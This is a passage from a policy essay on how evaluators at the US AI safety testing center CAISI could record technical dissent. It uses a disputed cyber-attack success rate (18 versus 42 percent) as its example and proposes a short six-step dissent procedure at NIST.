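The reported halt to capability reports in June 2026 is harder to classify. The administration may decide that publishing the abilities of the most advanced models helps adversaries, which is a policy judgment rather than a scientific one. The halt would be interference if officials released flattering results and withheld unflattering ones. The public cannot tell which happened, because the only evidence is in the unpublished reports.

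In all of these episodes, and in the dispute over international researchers, people with inside knowledge talked to reporters anonymously. The former officials who described the center's new relationship with the White House stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions for people still working there. Anonymous press reports can draw attention quickly, as the questions from Congress show, but they rarely settle a technical point, because an anonymous source cannot easily lay out the data and managers can decline to comment.

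### Whether a formal dissent is worth the risk

The best argument for recording dissent is that disputes about method recur. If CAISI allows this model one attempt per task, it will probably do the same for the next, so an objection that comes too late for one report can still improve later ones. A dated memo also protects its author. If hackers later use the model to break into real networks, investigators will want to know who thought the risk was modest, and an email with the results attached will be much better evidence than memories of a meeting.

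Having someone else submit an objection, the usual way to protect a dissenter's identity, would hardly work at CAISI. Perhaps two or three people ran the break-in tests, so everyone would know whose objection it was. International associates have more to lose than most, since NIST has been revising some of their agreements and has told some of them to find new laboratories. A young evaluator might also reasonably worry about finding work in an industry where a few companies do most of the hiring.

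The department could also require NIST to put a political appointee in charge of judging complaints. This should worry someone reporting a deleted finding more than someone disputing a method, because disputing a method does not require accusing anybody. An evaluator with a purely technical objection is usually better off not filing a complaint, because the officer may dismiss it and colleagues may take it as an attack.

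Companies might also object. They voluntarily let CAISI test unreleased models, and some might share less if a leaked record of internal disagreements about a model's dangers could embarrass them. But CAISI already holds the test results, so a two-page dissent would add little to what a leak could reveal. A company that withdrew because evaluators were allowed to disagree would also give the public a reason to doubt its model.

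For most technical disagreements, a short memo during the review takes little effort and is worth writing. A formal complaint makes sense mainly when the evaluator can show, preferably with dated drafts, that a finding was dropped for a reason unrelated to science. Neither guarantees an answer to the scientific question, and only a new procedure could.

### What NIST could adopt on its own

No one appears to have published a proposal for a dissent procedure at a government body that tests AI. Existing proposals focus on companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck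 Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people in the industry who report dangers, security flaws or lawbreaking related to AI. Both proposals are about warnings of danger, and neither would give the evaluator with the 42 percent figure a ruling on how many attempts to count.

NIST would not need a new law to let AI safety staff record technical dissent, because the Commerce Department already lets its bureaus have their own procedures if these do not conflict with the department's order or the White House's. The White House order puts an appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. Since a technical dissent is not an allegation of a violation, NIST could reasonably leave decisions about dissents to scientists.

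A procedure for CAISI would have to be much faster than the NRC's was under its 2023 rules, and much lighter, because the center has so few people. It could work like this:

1. Anyone who worked on an evaluation or reviewed it, including associates, may file a dissent of up to two pages before the report goes out. It identifies the disputed statement, proposes a replacement and attaches the evidence.
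2. The lead author replies in writing within five working days.
3. If they still disagree, two NIST scientists from outside CAISI give a written opinion within ten working days. At least one should be a statistician.
4. The official who will sign the report decides within five working days and gives reasons. If that official ordered the disputed change, the associate director for laboratory programs decides instead.
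5. The dissent and the replies go into the report's permanent file and accompany every copy that CAISI sends to another agency or the White House. A public report includes a short account of the disagreement, without names unless the dissenter agrees.
6. NIST publishes the yearly number of dissents and how many changed a report.

The whole process would take 20 working days, which is short enough to finish before a company releases its next model, at least at the pace Z.ai set in the summer of 2026. In an emergency, CAISI could send the report out immediately with a note that a dissent is pending. The evaluator in the break-in case might well lose under this procedure, but GSA or the White House would see both figures, 18 and 42 percent, and an explanation of the difference.

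Using reviewers from outside the center addresses the problem of size. NIST has many statisticians and measurement scientists who know little about AI but are qualified to judge whether one attempt or ten is the right basis for a claim. They also do not report directly to the head of CAISI, although they ultimately work for the same person as long as Raman holds both jobs.

As an even smaller first step, NIST could add a field to its publication database where any contributor can record an unresolved disagreement, and require a manager to respond before the report clears. NIST already plans to study the database for delays and to survey staff about the clearance policy. The survey could ask whether they had raised a technical objection and received an answer. These additions would take a few weeks of work and would show whether CAISI has enough disagreements to justify a full procedure.

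Even the full version would have serious limits. It would not cover objections to policy, and it would give dissenters no protection from a manager's retaliation beyond what existing law provides. A new director could abolish it unilaterally. It would also depend on CAISI writing reports, because an evaluator cannot attach a dissent to a conclusion that officials deliver only in conversation.
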